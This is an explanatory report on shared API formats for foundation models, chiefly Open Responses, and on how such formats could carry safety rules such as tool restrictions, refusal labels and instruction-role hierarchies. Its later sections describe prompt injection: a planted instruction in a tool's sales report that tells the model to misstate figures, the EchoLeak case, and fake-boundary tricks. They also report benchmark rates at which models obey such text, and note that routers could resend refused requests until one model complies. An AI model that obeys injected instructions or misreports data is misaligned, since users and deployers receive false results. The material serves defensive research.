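# Standardised input and output interfaces for foundation models as a way to build in safety requirements

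## What an interface standard is and how it could carry a safety requirement

A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data that can serve many tasks, from drafting letters to writing code. EU law calls it a general-purpose AI model. Most software that uses such a model sends a message over the internet to a company that runs the model and gets an answer back. Companies have mostly designed their own formats for these messages, but engineers have begun to write common formats so that one program can work with many companies' models. A common format could also carry safety requirements, such as a field that records who gave an instruction or a rule that requires the company's server to block certain actions. This idea has no founding text, and its parts are spread across specifications, laws, experiments and policy papers.

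### From a question to an answer

Suppose someone types "What is the weather in San Francisco?" into a travel app. The firm that built the app, called the deployer, has no model of its own. It sends requests to the provider, the firm that runs the model, through an API (application programming interface). An API is the set of messages by which one program asks another to do something.

The app first puts the question in a request. Open Responses' *Specification* defines an open format for calling models from many providers, in which a request is a short text in JSON, a notation of named fields and values. One field names the model, another holds the user's message, and a third lists tools the model may use, such as a weather lookup. A header carries a token that identifies the app's developer. The request may pass through a router, which forwards it to one of several providers.

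The provider's server turns the request's fields back into running text. *A Roadmap for Tamed Interactions with Large Language Models* (Scotti, Keim et al., 2025) explains that chat models learn a template during training: a system message with the main instructions, then the user's message, then the response. The model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), the software picks a token, and this repeats until the answer is complete. The server then puts the answer back into fields and returns it.

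If the answer depends on live data, the model first outputs a function call, which consists of a tool's name and its arguments. The travel app runs the weather lookup itself and sends the result to the provider in a second request. The model then generates the sentence that the user reads.

### Interface standards and their neighbours

An interface standard sets requirements for the compatibility of products or systems "at their points of interconnection", according to *interface standard* (2013), an entry in Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission. Standards for plugs and sockets are a familiar example. *Types of standards*, from the Croatian standards institute (HZN), lists interface standards alongside other kinds, including process and service standards, which set the requirements a process or service must meet to be fit for its purpose. For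 a translation model, an interface standard would fix only the format in which the request and the translation are sent, while a performance standard would limit the model's errors.

Management standards govern the firm. The best known in computing is ISO 27001, on information security. In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026) object that such a standard covers how a company runs its security but not how a deployed model behaves, which can change with prompts that nobody tried at certification. They propose a machine-readable "nutrition label" with figures for bias, energy use and the origin of training data. Software could read the label as it reads an API message, but the label describes a whole system, whereas an interface standard governs each request and reply.

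Standards bodies have tended to treat interoperability and safety as separate purposes. In a strategy guide for its committees, ISO/IEC (2006) listed interoperability separately from safety and from performance, and remarked that a standard for easing business and one for defining safety requirements "have little in common". A safety field in an API format combines the two purposes by putting a safety requirement into a document that engineers adopt for convenience.

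A standard also does not need an official body behind it. *Standardizing Intelligence* (2025) counts documents from private organisations as well as those from bodies like ISO. This wider definition is more useful for model APIs, where much of the standardisation has come from providers imitating each other. *Multi-Provider Inference API* (2025), from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's protocols, describes OpenAI's Responses API as a "de facto standard". That document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper without the standing of a standard, and its description is a judgement about the market rather than a measurement of market share.

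### MUST, SHOULD and MAY

Technical specifications use a few words in capital letters to show how binding each provision is. *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997), a memo that specification writers still cite, defines these words. MUST marks an absolute requirement. SHOULD lets an implementer depart from the text for a valid reason, after weighing the consequences. MAY makes a feature optional, provided that software with the feature and software without it can still work together.

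Open Responses uses MUST, SHOULD and MAY. A server MUST return its ordinary replies as JSON. When it shortens a conversation that is too long for the model, it SHOULD do so sensibly, for instance by keeping the system messages and the latest turns. It MAY offer faster and slower tiers of service.

Bradner also told writers to use these words sparingly, and only where systems need the rule to work together or where it limits behaviour that could cause harm. His example was a minor harm, machines resending data too often. Still, the second condition gives a safety requirement a legitimate place in a technical specification, provided its proposer can name the harm.

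A requirement marked MUST is only as binding as the specification that contains it. If the specification is voluntary, a provider that dislikes the requirement can stop claiming to conform.

### Format rules, server rules and behaviour rules

What a safety requirement can promise depends on the thing it governs: the message, the ordinary software on the server, or the model.

A format rule governs the shape of a message, and anyone can check it by reading the message. Open Responses requires every item, its basic unit of output, to have an identifier, a type and a status. A program can check this against a schema, a machine-readable description of the fields a message may or must contain. The first sample function call in the specification's May 2026 text is missing the required status field, and a reader can spot this error without running a model.

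Such a check confirms that a field is present, but not that its value is true. A firm could name one model in the reply while running a cheaper one. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a study of how to govern models in use, lists false statements about the deployed model among the threats that a dishonest deployer poses.

A server rule is one that ordinary software around the model enforces, whatever the model generates. For example, a request in Open Responses can show the model two tools, one to fetch a sales report and one to send an email, but permit only the first. If the model generates a call to the email tool anyway, the server MUST reject or suppress it. The same passage also states that the model MUST keep to the permitted tools, but that rule alone would be a far weaker safeguard because a model can fail to follow it. An engineer with access to the system can test the server's part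 by replacing the model with a short script that always outputs the forbidden call and checking whether the server blocks it.

Behaviour rules, such as "the model must refuse to explain how to build a bomb", govern what the model itself does. Providers train models to refuse such requests, but training only makes refusals more likely and doesn't guarantee them, and the same request in different words may get a different answer. Testers can only send many requests and count the failures. Yoo (2026), in *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack*, notes that a model that is right 99.999 per cent of the time still errs, on average, once in a hundred thousand cases. At ten million requests a day, it would make about a hundred errors daily.

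Other industries have a similar split. Yoo reports that a safety standard for automated driving from the IEEE, an engineers' association, lists twenty-three attributes that inspection can verify and six that only real-world use can demonstrate.

Engineers can sometimes turn a behaviour rule into a server rule. A model may produce broken JSON, for example, or, in a case Scotti and colleagues mention, fail to close a parenthesis when calling another program. Better prompts and further training make such errors less likely but do not eliminate them. Some software therefore applies a formal grammar during generation to steer the output into the required structure, and OpenAI's and Google's APIs offer to produce JSON that fits a given schema. To the extent that the software enforces the structure, the requirement no longer depends on the model's behaviour. The main doubt about building safety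 requirements into an interface is that a message can have the right structure but harmful content, and no comparable grammar exists for truth or harm.

### The gap between a provider's own products and everyone else's

Much of this stems from the policy complaint that AI companies protect their own products better than the products others build through their APIs. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, made that complaint in February 2024, before the shared formats existed, in *Generative AI Should Be Developed and Deployed Responsibly at Every Level for Everyone*.

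Users of a company's own chatbot could not change its content filters. A deployer using the same model through the API had to accept a usage policy, but further safeguards were mostly recommended, not required. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service was the exception, with a required filter that worked alongside the model. A person who came across abuse in a deployer's app had almost no way to report it to the company whose model the app used, and complaining to the deployer achieves little when the deployer is breaking the rules.

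Behaviour rules reached every deployer because refusal training is part of the model. Server rules covered filters and reporting channels, which belonged to the company's own website and mostly stayed there.

The Center for American Progress worked largely from published terms, policies and help pages, which are good evidence of what companies required on paper in January 2024 but not of how much harm came through their APIs. It proposed that content moderation be on by default, that any deployer wanting it off justify this in writing, and that deployers disclose which model they use. It wanted a "standardized framework" of duties and did not propose a common message format, but such a format would have room for both the moderation default, as a server rule, and the model disclosure, as a required field.

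Yoo, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, is less worried about deployers. He argues that the firm that supplies the final product bears most of the liability and so has strong reasons to keep bad products off the market. That seems right for a bank or a hospital, but it is less convincing for the first scenario on the think tank's list, an app built on a provider's API to generate malware.

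It is hard to say how much of the complaint still holds in late 2026, because both the politics and the technology have changed. The Center for American Progress (2024) sent its report to the US standards agency NIST in September 2024, and the government has since revoked the executive order on which several of the report's recommendations rested. Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, rated twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and enforcing rules on models in use, and found that fifteen use technology already in commercial production at a major provider. A second rater repeated seven of the ratings, agreed on five, and was one step more cautious on the other two.

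These ratings show that the mechanisms exist. The complaint was about whether providers require deployers to use them, and only a new comparison of current API terms could settle that. Ansari also says that the ratings assume a cooperative deployer and a user of low to medium capability, and that no mechanism is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

### Why the interface is an attractive place for a rule

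The first attraction is reach, because a provider builds its server once and every app that uses its API goes through that server. Nobody seems to have a good count of how many apps depend on a small number of interfaces. The Center for American Progress expected the vast majority of use to come through third parties' API calls, and cited a forecast that more than 80 per cent of enterprises would have used generative AI APIs or models, or deployed applications built on them, by 2026. Both are predictions, and neither measures how many apps share the same interface.

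The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, a measure of computation. But a trained model can gain capability in use, through repeated sampling, longer reasoning or access to tools, and a training threshold does not capture those gains. Ansari therefore proposes to govern the inference call, a single use of the trained model, which is also the unit an API format applies to.

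Compatibility could help a safety feature spread. The newer version of the Internet-Draft, the IETF's *Multi-Provider Inference API* (2026), follows a "compatibility-first" principle, under which existing applications keep working unchanged and those that adopt the extensions gain extra functions. A safety field could likewise start as an optional extension and become a requirement once enough providers support it. However, if old software can ignore the field without breaking, a careless deployer can ignore it too. Server rules have less of this problem, because the server can block a forbidden call whether or not the app supports the rule.

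Firms that build on each other's services need a way to verify what they receive, or they operate, as Yoo puts it, "on the honor system". A conformance test checks whether an implementation follows a specification, and it can run automatically for format rules and many server rules. Behaviour rules are harder to check because they require repeated sampling, which has limits that no message format removes.

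Yoo also doubts that one standard could serve cars, health care and criminal justice. He expects each industry to have its own standard, perhaps with a common core. If he is right, the safety content of a general API format would have to come from that core. The core could cover who gave an instruction, which tools the model may use and what the system did, since these questions arise in every industry. But what counts as a safe answer about a drug dose is a medical question that a common message format shouldn't try to settle.

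## Open Responses and other shared formats for calling a model

Open Responses is the most developed attempt at a common format for model APIs, and nearly all of it comes from formats that OpenAI designed for its own customers. It is meant to let a program written for one provider's model run on another's with little change. It also has a few safety features, most of them optional.

### From Chat Completions to the Agentic AI Foundation

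OpenAI's older format, Chat Completions, treats each exchange as a conversation. The request contains a list named `messages`, and the reply contains a list named `choices` with one or more candidate answers. Other companies copied the format for their own products, although no committee had approved it.

In March 2025 OpenAI released a successor, the Responses API. It replaced `messages` with `input`, and replaced the candidate answers with a list of typed items in the order the model produced them. One item may hold reasoning, the next a function call, and a later one the text for the user. This suits a model that searches, reasons about the results and searches again before it answers.

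Open Responses turned that format into a public specification on 15 January 2026. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) welcomed it the same day, in *Open Responses*, as the standardisation effort he had most wanted for language models. He had hoped for a standard based on Chat Completions, because so many products had already cloned it, but he accepted the choice of Responses, which OpenAI had designed for newer features such as reasoning traces. One sample request in the specification still puts the conversation in `messages`, a Chat Completions field that the project's schema doesn't contain.

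As of late November 2026, Open Responses' *Changelog* (2026) listed only one revision, published on 24 April 2026. It added a persistent connection over which a program can send successive requests, a way to compress a long conversation, and a label that separates a model's running commentary from its final answer. None of the listed changes concerned safety.

On 22 October 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced that OpenAI had contributed Open Responses to it. The foundation (AAIF) is a fund of the Linux Foundation and hosts shared projects for AI agents, which are models that act through tools. Its best-known project, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), connects AI applications to outside tools and data. The foundation had ten projects by then, up from three in December 2025. Its chief technology officer, Manik Surtani, described its job as building shared standards without any single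 company controlling the outcome. OpenAI's influence is still easy to see in the April schema, which gives OpenAI's server as the default address and describes the reasoning settings as applying to "gpt-5 and o-series models only".

### Which companies support it

The launch partners included the router OpenRouter and Hugging Face, which distributes open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). They also included LM Studio and vLLM, which are programs for running such models on the user's own machines. Willison expected OpenRouter alone to make almost every existing model available in the new format. OpenRouter's *Create a response* now documents an endpoint (an address to which programs send requests) that returns responses in the "OpenResponses API format".

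In July 2026 the Open Responses website listed twelve backers: those four, OpenAI, Nvidia, AWS, Databricks, Red Hat, Vercel, Ollama and Llama Stack. Most mainly host, route or run models that other firms trained. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft were not listed, although the specification names Anthropic and Google's Gemini among the systems that a shared request format should work with.

The presence or absence of a firm's logo doesn't prove whether its servers accept the format. Microsoft's Azure cloud also has a Responses endpoint. Microsoft's *Create a model response* documents it, including additions such as a header for the individual user's identity. The endpoint derives from the same earlier interface as Open Responses, but offering it does not commit Microsoft to the shared specification or its future revisions.

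Among the leading developers of frontier models, only OpenAI clearly supports Open Responses, which began as OpenAI's own format. Programs can still use Open Responses to call other developers' models through intermediaries that translate between formats. The intermediary would then have to preserve any safety feature in Open Responses when translating into a format whose owner never agreed to that feature.

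### A sales report, step by step

The specification's fullest example is a request with the instruction "Summarize the latest sales data and then draft a follow-up email." Its `input` is a list containing one item, a message from the user. The example omits the item's type, which the schema requires, so a strict checker would reject it.

The request then defines two tools. `get_latest_sales_report` takes a region, and `send_email` takes a recipient, a subject and a body. Each definition has a small schema for the arguments and a plain-language description that helps the model decide whether to call the tool. A last field permits only `get_latest_sales_report`, with the effect described in the previous section.

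As with the weather lookup, the model outputs a function call, and the deployer's software fetches the report and sends it back in a second request. The call and the result are items that share an identifier, so that the model can match them. The model may then call another tool or write its answer. Here the answer would contain a summary and a draft email, which the user or the deployer's software would still have to send.

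The second request can refer to the previous reply instead of repeating the conversation, and the server MUST then place the earlier input and output before the new input. If the server kept the conversation only in the memory of an open connection and has lost it, it MUST return an error rather than continue without the missing part.

Some tools run on the provider's side and others run in the deployer's code. InfoQ (2026) describes how a provider can search documents and summarise the findings within one round trip, while a tool in the deployer's code makes the provider wait. Running the tool helps the deployer with oversight, because they can inspect each call before it runs. When the provider runs the tool, the deployer learns about the call from the reply. MCP tools run on an outside server, but the deployer does not get control first.

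Under the specification, each call to a tool on the provider's side should have a "receipt", an item that records how the model invoked the tool, the status of the call and the result. This "should" is in lower case, and the specification defines such words as binding only when capitalised, so the receipt is not binding.

Each item also has a state, which is in progress while the model is generating it, completed once the model finishes, and incomplete if the model uses up its token allowance partway through. An incomplete item MUST be the last one, and the whole response is then incomplete too. Software that sends emails can therefore tell a finished call from one that was cut off in the middle of the recipient's address.

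A deployer can ask the server to stream the reply, which means sending it in pieces as the model generates it. Open Responses streams named events, each with a sequence number, whereas many older systems stream raw text. For the sales report, one event would announce a new function call and give at least the tool's name, several more would deliver fragments of the arguments, and further events would close the item and then the response. Every event marks an addition to an object or a change in its state, so a program can follow the model's progress without guessing from the text.

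When something fails, the server returns an error object with a type, a message for humans and sometimes a more specific code. The specification's May 2026 text lists five types:

| Error type | Meaning | HTTP status |
|---|---|---|
| `server_error` | The server failed internally, and a later attempt may succeed | 500 |
| `invalid_request` | The request has a mistake that the client can fix | 400 |
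| `not_found` | The requested resource does not exist or is out of reach | 404 |
| `model_error` | The model failed on a valid request | 500 |
| `too_many_requests` | The client exceeded its permitted rate | 429 |

The error types help a program decide whether to retry, correct the request or stop. None covers a request that a provider has blocked on safety grounds. The text is also inconsistent in places. For example, its sample error has the type `invalid_request_error`, which is not in the list.

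### Compliance and extensions

An API complies with Open Responses if it "implements this spec directly or is a proper superset" of it. A provider may therefore add features but may not remove or redefine those in the spec.

Anyone with an API key can check a provider's claim to comply with Open Responses. The test suite on the Open Responses website takes a server's address and a model's name, sends requests and validates the replies against the schema. This checks format rules well, but it does not establish that a server blocks forbidden tool calls, because a forbidden call has the same structure as a permitted one.

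The schema is also weaker than the text it accompanies. The text requires every item to have a status, but the April schema defines no status field for reasoning items or compressed conversations. A provider that omits the status from its reasoning items breaks the written rule but still passes a check against the schema. Anyone adding a safety requirement to Open Responses would have to write it into the text, the schema and the tests.

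Providers that create new types of item MUST prefix the type with their own name, as in `openai:web_search_call`. The prefix prevents two providers from using one name for different things, and it shows anyone reading the logs which provider created an item. Programs SHOULD be able to handle items they don't recognise, for instance by ignoring them, and they MUST be able to ignore new streaming events safely. New fields inside existing items need no prefix, but the specification advises providers to make them optional, document them, and avoid basing agreements between vendors on them.

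These rules work better for experimenting with safety features than for requiring them. For example, a provider might add an item called `acme:content_warning` to mark unverified medical advice. A deployer's program could drop the warning, show the advice, and still follow the specification.

To bind everyone, the warning would have to become part of the core specification. Under the specification, the project's steering committee should consider features for the core that "gain broad adoption among frontier models". Many useful conveniences can enter the core this way, but the process suits safety features poorly, because people usually propose a standard for them when providers have not adopted them on their own.

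### Safety features in the schema

The specification's text contains little about safety, so most of the safety-related material is in the schema. The field list in Open Responses' *Reference Endpoints* (2026) confirms that the main elements date from the launch version.

In the April schema of Open Responses (2026), a message from the model can contain ordinary text or a part of type `refusal`, and a streamed refusal has its own events. This lets a program recognise a refusal without interpreting its wording. The refusal part has a field for a free-text explanation but none for a category, so the label doesn't show whether the model refused because it suspected a crime or because the question was outside the app's purpose. The specification also doesn't require providers to use the label. Its written text doesn't mention refusals and wrongly describes every message from a model as containing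 ordinary output text, though a message can hold only a refusal.

Another is the `safety_identifier`, a string of up to 64 characters for monitoring and abuse detection. A deployer can send a stable code for each user. OpenAI recommends but doesn't require these codes, which it uses to trace high-risk requests and to block one user instead of the deployer's whole organisation. It has also released a dashboard of blocked requests sorted by identifier, according to its *Changelog*. The shared format requires none of this. The field must appear in every reply, but its value may be null, and a provider could return the code unchanged without doing any monitoring.

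The shared schema has no field for results from safety filters. OpenAI's own Responses API can return one moderation result for the input and another for the output, each with categories, scores and a yes-or-no flag, but these results don't block anything. In *New feature*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user complained that the model still processes a flagged input.

OpenAI's API has a second safety control that the shared schema lacks. A request can name the access programme under which the customer uses the model for cybersecurity work, and OpenAI's *Create a model response* lists a standard level and two special ones. The superset rule allows OpenAI to offer both controls only in its own API, so a deployer who writes only to the shared format gets fewer safety controls than one who writes to OpenAI's.

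The format has no filter field or safety error, so a provider that blocks a request could return a refusal, an `invalid_request` error with its own code, or an incomplete response with a free-text reason. All three would fit the format. A deployer who wanted to count blocked requests across four providers would first have to learn how each one reports them.

A few general-purpose settings are also useful for safety. A deployer whose safety instructions come at the start of a long conversation can forbid the server to shorten it, and the server MUST then return an error instead of silently cutting text. Another setting, on by default, pads streamed messages with filler, which makes it harder for someone watching encrypted traffic to guess the text from the size of each piece. Deployers can also attach up to sixteen custom labels to a request, for example to mark it as coming from a child's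 account, but providers don't have to know what the labels mean.

The schema partly provides the model disclosure that the Center for American Progress proposed. It requires every reply to name the model that generated it, but only the deployer sees that reply and would still have to inform the public. The schema does not address the moderation default that the think tank also proposed.

The format has two other mechanisms relevant to safety, the tool restriction from the sales example and fields where providers may reveal, summarise or encrypt a model's reasoning. The tool restriction is the strongest safety rule in Open Responses, but its stated purpose is mostly to save money. It lets a deployer change the permitted tools without invalidating the provider's stored copy of the prompt, which avoids the cost of processing the prompt again. This is somewhat encouraging, because engineers accepted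 a strict server rule when it also solved a practical problem.

### Who can change the specification

Open Responses' *Technical Charter* (2026) sets out the rules for changing the format. The project adopted the charter on 21 October 2026, the day before the project's transfer was announced. The charter defines the mission as giving developers a shared schema so that they can describe requests and outputs once and run them anywhere "with minimal translation", and the mission does not mention safety.

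Some safety features could still be added despite that omission. A common code for blocked requests would spare developers from handling each provider's version, so its supporters could justify it as an aid to portability. They could make the same case for a common format for filter results. A rule requiring providers to run a filter would be harder to justify this way, because it would not make programs easier to move between providers.

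A technical steering committee makes the decisions. Its first voting members are the project's maintainers, who have permission to change the project's files. Anyone may contribute, and a contributor becomes a maintainer if a majority of the committee approves. Members try to reach consensus, and if they can't, they each get one vote. Half of the members make a quorum and a majority of those present decides, so three members of a ten-person committee could pass a change. A vote by email needs a majority of all members. An amendment to the charter needs two-thirds of all members and the approval of LF Projects, the Linux Foundation company that holds the project's trademarks.

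A handful of engineers could add a field to a shared format within weeks, without any government's agreement. That is unusually easy for a safety advocate to achieve, but the engineers could remove the field just as easily.

Votes belong to individuals rather than companies, and the charter does not limit how many maintainers may work for the same employer. Surtani's promise that no single company will control the outcome therefore depends on who the maintainers are and whom they admit. The charter forbids the project from excluding participants because of competitive interests, and it calls for open meetings and visible decisions. It reserves no seats for deployers, users or regulators, although the committee may change how it picks its voting members.

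### Choosing and switching providers automatically

Once several providers accept the same request, software can choose among them. *Multi-Provider Extensions for Agentic AI Inference APIs* (Chen, Jalil and Cocker, 2025), an Internet-Draft by two Red Hat employees and one Verizon employee, proposes rules for a router that does this. It describes OpenAI's Responses API as a de facto standard.

The proposal is an individual draft, which anyone may submit, and not an IETF standard. It is intended only as an informational document, and in early March 2026 the IETF's status page showed no publication stream for it. The second version, by Chen, Jalil and Cocker (2026), gives its expiry date as 15 September 2026, so the draft has lapsed unless they have filed a third version since. It is still useful as a detailed account of what routers could do with a shared format.

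A program can let the router choose a model by writing `auto` in place of the model's name. The router identifies the type of task, such as coding or creative writing, and compares the strengths of the available models. It also applies any limits set in optional headers, such as those on cost, delay or quality. In one example, a program requests a data summary at the lowest cost with a quality score of at least 0.85. The router picks a Cohere model at 0.08 over an OpenAI model at 0.15 and an Anthropic model at 0.25. These figures are illustrative. If the program names a particular model, the router should use that model.

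Failover means switching to another provider when the first one fails. In the draft's example, a user asks for help with code that divides by zero, and provider A explains the error. The user then asks for corrected code, but provider A does not respond in time. The router retrieves the saved conversation, sends all of it to provider B and returns B's answer with a header that records the switch. In another example, the best provider is too slow and the next has a queue of 150 requests, so the router uses a third, whose estimated quality is 0.82 instead of 0.95.

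The conversation continues as normal for the user, but the second provider may have trained its model to refuse different things and may run different filters. Chen and colleagues list four routing strategies, based on cost, latency, quality and capability. A deployer who tested an app's safety with one model could end up serving another when demand is high.

The draft's response headers can name the provider and the model and list the alternatives that the router considered. In the draft's examples, however, the body of the reply gives the model as `auto`. Open Responses requires that field to name the model that generated the response, so a program that reads only the body would not be able to identify the model. The examples also mix two formats, using the Responses address with `messages` and `choices`, which are Chat Completions fields.

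Routing could also undermine refusals. A standard refusal label would let any router detect a refusal and send the same request to the next provider until a model complied. The draft's failovers respond to delays and overload, and none of the examples treat a refusal as a failure. A rule against rerouting refused requests would have to bind routers as well as providers.

A header could also carry safety requirements from the program to the router. In the draft's medical example, the program marks its data as sensitive and requests compliance with HIPAA, the American health privacy law. The router rejects one provider for insufficient compliance and another because of where it stores data. A deployer could in principle require output filtering in the same way, but the router would need reliable evidence of which providers filter outputs. In the medical example, the evidence of compliance is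 a field with the value "certified".

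## Marking who gave each instruction

A request to a foundation model often combines standing instructions from the deployer, a question from the end user, and a document that neither of them wrote, returned by a tool. A shared format can label each piece with its source, so that the deployer's rules take priority over a stranger's web page. It is easy to check that the format includes these labels, but respecting them depends on the model's behaviour. In a 2026 test where tool output conflicted with the user's request, some models kept to the request every time and others almost never did.

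### How a role label reaches the model

Each message in a request has a `role` field. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, defines five roles. System messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from the deployer, and user messages from the end user. Assistant messages are the model's earlier replies, and tool messages hold program output. The application, not the model, sets the role.

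Ordinary software cannot confuse a message's role with its content, because they sit in different fields. But the model never receives those fields, because the server's chat template merges all the messages into one sequence of tokens. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that the role labels become special tokens in this sequence. A special token is an entry in the model's vocabulary that marks structure, such as the start of a user's turn.

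The model computes each new token from the whole sequence, so a sentence in a document can steer the reply as an instruction would. Training can make the model more likely to treat the text after a tool marker as information, but it cannot guarantee this.

Some templates don't mark system and user text separately. Google's open-weight model Gemma 3 27B has no separate system role, so its template puts the system text into the user's turn. In *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), moving an instruction from the user's message to the system message made Gemma 3 only two percentage points more likely to follow it.

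A label can also be wrong from the start. OpenAI lets deployers send any sequence of developer, user and assistant messages, including assistant messages the model never wrote. It describes the user role as a catch-all for data the model should have. A deployer who pastes a web page into a user message therefore gives the page the user's label, and the request still passes a schema check.

### A sales report with an instruction inside it

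Suppose the deployer in the earlier sales example adds a developer message: "Report every figure exactly as it appears in the source." The tool then returns the report, which contains a planted instruction for AI systems to say sales rose in every region, although they fell in two.

The format has worked correctly so far. Open Responses gives the results of function calls their own type of item, so any program can check where the line came from. But the model now receives both the deployer's instruction and the report's instruction in the same sequence. If it follows the report's instruction, the user gets a false summary in valid JSON with the status "completed".

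This is prompt injection, in which a model wrongly treats text in a document or web page as an instruction. The tool restriction in Open Responses would stop the model from emailing the report to an outsider, but it would not correct the summary. The danger also exists outside tests. Balp-Straffon and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a 2025 case in which a malicious email could make an AI product leak confidential files without the victim clicking on anything.

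### Who outranks whom

The October 2025 version of the *Model Spec* ranks instructions by their source:

| Level | Source | What can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Fixed rules in the *Model Spec* | Nothing |
| System | OpenAI's rules and system messages | Root |
| Developer | The deployer's messages | Root and system |
| User | The end user's messages | All of the above |
| Guideline | OpenAI's adjustable defaults | All of the above, even by implication |
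| No authority | Tool output, earlier replies, quoted or untrusted text | Not applicable |

A later message overrides an earlier one at the same level. In the sales example, the model should follow the deployer's instruction and ignore the line in the report.

A higher-level instruction can delegate authority to a tool. McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), in *IH-Benchmark*, give the example of a system message that instructs the model to obey an authenticated permission checker. The checker's decision then has authority because of the system message. A document that merely claims to contain such a decision gains no authority by arriving through a tool.

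OpenAI has since revised the *Model Spec* at least twice. The revision of 29 October 2026 reorganised the document around five values and added guidance on oversight, memory and side effects, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which collects the company's announcements. The announcement does not mention a change to the levels of authority.

Other developers use the same labels differently. In OpenAI's scheme, system messages come from OpenAI, but McCauley and colleagues use them for instructions from a health, finance or retail business, which OpenAI would call a developer. Gemma 3 has no system role. A common standard would have to define who system messages come from before specifying which other messages they outrank.

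Even within OpenAI, the rules for tools are not quite consistent. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper on training models to respect the order of priority among roles, defines that order as a procedure. The procedure starts with every possible reply and takes the roles in turn: system, developer, user, tool. At each step it discards the replies that break that role's instructions. If that would leave no replies, it skips those instructions. In symbols, if C<sub>i</sub> is the set of replies that role i allows, the permitted set B<sub>i</sub> is B<sub>i−1</sub> ∩ C<sub>i</sub> when that overlap contains at least one reply, and B<sub>i−1</sub> otherwise.

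Suppose a web page contains an instruction to end the summary with an emoji, and nobody has forbidden emojis. The model should add one under this procedure, because no higher-priority instruction conflicts with the request, but not under the *Model Spec*, which gives tool output no authority. The stricter rule seems better for a standard, since a deployer cannot list in advance every instruction that a web page might contain.

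### How often models keep to the order

In 2024, Wallace and colleagues introduced the idea of training a model to rank its instructions by source. According to Guo and colleagues, the original levels were system, user and tool, in that order, and OpenAI later added the developer between system and user. If a system message says not to reveal a PIN and the user asks for it, a model trained this way should refuse.

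Tests soon showed that the labels alone had little effect. *Control Illusion* (2025) gave models pairs of contradictory instructions, such as "answer only in English" and "answer only in French", and found that separating system and user prompts did not establish a reliable order of priority. *IHEval* (2025) extended such tests to conversation history and tool outputs.

Balp-Straffon and colleagues tested eight models on 41 pairs of incompatible instructions about format, wording and style. A program could check whether a model had followed each instruction. Each model followed at least 94 per cent of the instructions when there was no conflict. When the system message and the user disagreed, the models followed the system message in 10 to 96 per cent of cases.

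The researchers also put both instructions in the user's message, to measure the effect of the system label. The label made Gemma 4 31B 45 percentage points more likely to obey the system instruction, but made Meta's Llama 3.1 8B 29 points less likely to obey it.

A simple classifier could nevertheless predict from Llama's internal activity, before the model wrote anything, which instruction the model would follow. Its balanced accuracy was 97 per cent, compared with 80 per cent for a prediction based on the type and wording of the conflict. By adjusting the internal activity during generation, the researchers raised compliance with the system message from 13 to 53 per cent on four of the conflicts. The model could evidently have followed the system message more often than it did. However, this part of the study covers only one small model, and none of the conflicts concerned safety.

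*IH-Benchmark* is broader and closer to the sales example. McCauley and colleagues at the AI security company HiddenLayer ran 2,323 conflict scenarios five times on each of 32 model configurations. In some, the user asked for something the system message forbade. In the others, a tool's output contained an instruction the user had not given. Some of the tool scenarios used simulated coding, retail and health-support systems, in which the model chose its own tool calls.

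The table gives the percentage of conflicts in which selected models followed the higher-ranking source. The last two columns cover tool conflicts, first with no warning in the system message, then with a detailed warning about prompt injection.

| Model | System over user | User over tool | No warning | Detailed warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (medium reasoning) | 98.3 | 97.2 | 93.7 | 99.5 |
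| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B (reasoning) | 95.6 | 93.0 | 84.2 | 99.5 |
| Grok 4.20 (reasoning) | 92.7 | 61.2 | 31.0 | 88.9 |
| GLM 5 | 86.3 | 71.9 | 61.4 | 83.4 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 77.7 | 32.6 | 31.6 | 35.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1 | 33.7 | 28.6 | 40.2 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.5 |
| Mean of all 32 | 84.6 | 69.6 | 63.4 | 76.2 |

The models passed more than 96 per cent of the control scenarios, which contained no conflict, so most of their failures did not come from a general inability to do the task. They also rarely passed by giving up on the task. In a sample of 10,000 tool conflicts that models had passed, a judge model rated about 96 per cent of the tasks as fully or substantially complete.

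Deployers can already add a warning to any system message with almost no effort. The warning nearly tripled Grok's score but barely helped Nova, which started from the same level. A standard that required only the warning would therefore protect some deployers and give others false confidence.

Models were better at resisting instructions to take dangerous actions than instructions to subtly distort information. When a tool's output contained an instruction to close other customers' support tickets, they ignored it 94 per cent of the time on average. When the instruction was to misreport the information they had found, as in the sales example, they ignored it only 45 per cent of the time. A false summary is also harder to catch afterwards than an unauthorised action.

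The researchers also tried adding formatting that made the planted instruction appear to be outside the tool's output. Average compliance with the user's request fell from 75 to 70 per cent. This fake boundary misled some models even though the server had labelled the text correctly.

The tested models are now several releases old. The newest were GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November 2026. The scenarios also came from fixed templates and had a single user turn, so a perfect score does not show that a model would withstand an attacker who keeps adjusting the text.

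### Training and architecture

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini against an attacker of roughly that kind. They wrote simple tasks with a rule in a high-ranking message, such as "include the word 'kiwi'" or "never reveal the PIN". A second model then wrote a lower-ranking message meant to make GPT-5-Mini break the rule, tested it and revised it based on the result. A short program scored the replies, and reinforcement learning strengthened the behaviour that scored well.

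A model can score well in such training just by refusing everything that looks suspicious. The researchers therefore included harmless requests that resembled forbidden ones and counted refusing them as a failure.

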